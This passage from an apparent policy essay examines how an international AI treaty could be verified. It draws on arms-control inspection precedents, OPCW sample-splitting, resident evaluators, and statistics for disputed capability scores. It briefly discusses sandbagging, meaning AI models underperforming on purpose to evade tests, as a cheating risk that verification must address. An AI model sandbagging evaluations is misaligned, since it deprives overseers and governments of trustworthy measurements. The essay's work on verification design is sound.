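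Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The law professor Rozenshtein called the government's letter "standardless" and said it relied on contested technical facts. An American company can challenge such a letter in an American court, but a Chinese laboratory that received one under a treaty would need another way to contest it.

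In September 2026 Anthropic granted outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that these evaluators had begun work. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside laboratories with access like an employee's. The plan would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and let the government block training or release, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). VandeHei and Allen, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

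David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued in September that liability for faulty products should discipline AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

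Both critics distrust the company's motives, and their criticism matters most for deciding who appoints the evaluators. An evaluator who works inside the laboratory can see failed experiments and unreleased versions that no outside test would reveal. But if the company can end the arrangement, the evaluator has a reason to please the company. Product liability, the remedy Sacks prefers, would not help a treaty because it applies only after harm has occurred and depends on a court that both sides accept.

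Amodei does not propose a treaty on general systems. The September essay called for coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls, and Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. A single government also controls each arrangement described so far, and can waive it, change it or keep its standards secret. A treaty would give a rival government the right to attend the tests, use a test that both governments have read, and set consequences that neither could cancel alone.

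### What older inspectorates did

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use this example in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which analyzes 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. The example is an encouraging precedent for resident inspectors, but the inspectors at Votkinsk watched what left the plant, while an AI evaluator with an employee's access would see how the laboratory makes its models.

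In an analysis from a two-day event at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 95% of mechanisms in two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors. In treaties with more parties, 47.4% used inspectors from an institution, about ten times the share in two-party treaties. Mutual inspection is harder to arrange among a hundred governments than between two, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They therefore recommend a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. By the same precedents, a deal between only the United States and China would probably rely on the two countries' own inspectors.

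Two-party inspection also tends to be more thorough. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START received 58.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. The team chose the weights, so the exact figures mean little, but the broad pattern is plausible because each of two equal rivals can demand the same concessions it makes. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial exception. It had several parties and used inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), yet scored 48.8, so an institution can run intrusive inspections if the politics allow it.

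Chemical weapons inspectors use a procedure that would suit disputed AI tests well. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can split an inspection sample and send parts to at least two designated laboratories in different countries, and the inspected state may keep a part for its own analysis. Laboratories earn and keep their designation by passing regular proficiency tests. The OPCW also sends them control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without saying which is which. The IAEA codes its environmental samples so that the laboratories analysing them do not know where they came from.

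A model is easier to divide among testing teams than a chemical sample, because every copy with the same hash is identical. The copies would have to stay in a guarded building, where an American team, a Chinese team and one from a third country could test the same file separately. The organisers would include control models, some truly narrow and some general but trained to look narrow. If a team wrongly flagged the narrow controls, as AISI's blue team flagged honest models in the auditing game, both governments would know how much to trust its other verdicts. Hiding the identity of each model would be harder than with chemicals, because a tester can question a language model and may recognise its style.

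Staffing such a body would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and the pay of senior frontier AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The same number of AI testers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. The treaty's parties could afford this, but they would have to accept paying inspectors about ten times the usual rate. A limit on service like the OPCW's seven years would also force testers out just as they became experienced. The body would need authority to revise its tests without a new negotiation, because AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely hold.

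In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Firms would join to keep access to lucrative markets. Such a body would have plenty of skilled staff, but companies should not vote on verdicts they profit from.

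### A contract that needed a ruling on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft faced a commercial version of the same problem. Their contract gave Microsoft a share of OpenAI's revenue until OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to deny it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Their announcement did not specify the panel's members, tests or standard of proof.

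The companies revised the deal in April 2026. OpenAI's payments would now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a capped total. This left the panel with little to decide, so the deal is a precedent for agreeing to appoint judges, but not for how they would reach a verdict. Two partners with good lawyers and a common legal system preferred an end date and a payment cap to a ruling on generality. Treaty negotiators can't make that substitution where the treaty's limit depends on whether a system is general, so they would have to write down the details that the companies left out.

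### How much verification is enough

Even with better tests, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and illustrates it with the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical finding. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

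Science limited the argument, since instruments have known detection limits and some ways of cheating are costly. But politicians could choose which uncertainties to stress. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that would make this easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

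Sandbagging could play the same part in an AI treaty. It is a real problem that no test can rule out completely, so an opponent could always demand a more intrusive test. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance which kinds of cheating a test must catch, have independent teams repeat the results, and let a jointly trusted panel publish its conclusions and their uncertainty while keeping its methods secret. A government could still reject the treaty, but it would find it harder to present a political objection as a technical one.

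Joint work could start before any treaty exists. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley warns that AI moves too fast for such a long process and recommends short cycles of joint testing, which could begin unofficially. American and Chinese institutes could sensibly start by repeating the 2024 pilot on an open model.

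### A disputed score

In the earlier example, the Chinese medical model has a 20% ceiling on hacking. The Chinese team scores it at 16% and the American team at 24%, each on its own random sample of 100 questions. No treaty has rules for this case, so the procedure below is one possibility.

The teams should first check whether chance could explain the gap. For true scores near 20%, the standard error of the difference between two such tests is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/100), or 5.7 points. Two honest teams would differ by 8 points or more about 16% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of bad faith. If both teams had used the same questions, the gap would more likely come from their prompts, software or token budgets. They could then compare code and logs, as the three institutes did in 2024.

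China will want to see the questions its model allegedly answered, and the United States will want to keep them secret for later inspections. A small panel could read the questions and transcripts inside the guarded building, with one expert from each side and a third whom both accept. The treaty could then allow disputed questions to be released to both governments and retired, except for any that contain hazardous knowledge, which would stay sealed. A retest would need new questions, so the parties would have to write a large reserve before the first dispute.

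Either side should be able to demand a retest, but a right that depends on an accusation may go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a challenge inspection, and the inspected state may not refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No state has used the procedure. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such rights tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful patron, and they recommend automatic triggers based on unusual computing activity. Test scores could provide another trigger. If two teams disagreed about whether a model was over the ceiling, a retest would follow without anyone alleging a violation.

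*Who bears the burden of proof?* The table shows which scores, in whole percentages, would settle the matter at 95% confidence if the third team ran the retest with 400 new questions.

| Questions | Owner can show compliance | Neither side can prove its case | Inspectors can show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% or less | 14% to 28% | 29% or more |
| 400 | 16% or less | 17% to 24% | 25% or more |

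If the retest gives 22%, the result is still in the middle column, and a model whose true score is exactly 20% would usually stay there however many questions the team asked. The treaty therefore needs a rule for unproven cases. For a first certificate, the owner should carry the burden of proof, as the owner did under START for very large bombers, because the owner asked for the exemption and controls most of the evidence. A borderline model with a true score of 15% would then fail to prove compliance on a 400-question test about a quarter of the time. Once a model has a certificate, the burden should shift to the challenger, or a rival could keep an honest laboratory in permanent litigation.

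While a disputed score is under review, switching the model off would stop medical work over what might be a statistical accident, but leaving it alone would give a violator time to copy it. A middle course would be to record the hash of every known copy at once and restrict the model to its declared medical work on monitored computers, with no further training or new connections. These restrictions would have to start as soon as the disputed score appears. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours between inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the disputed site, and an engineer can copy a model file in far less time.

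*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation, its developer should pause some of its research and notify other AI companies, which would pause related work too. The companies would resume only when they met set safety thresholds. In a treaty, such a rule would discourage frivolous challenges, because the challenger's own laboratories would also have to stop. A state that was far behind might still accept a pause in order to slow the leader, so the treaty would need a short time limit on pauses. AISI's hardest hacking runs had median times of 15 to 43 hours, which suggests that a team with its questions ready could finish a retest within weeks.

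If the retest proves a breach, Daley's suggested penalties start with closer inspection and escalate to suspending access to the other side's markets. The panel could issue the finding but could not make China delete the model. The United States would have to decide whether a score of 25% justified a trade dispute or leaving the treaty.
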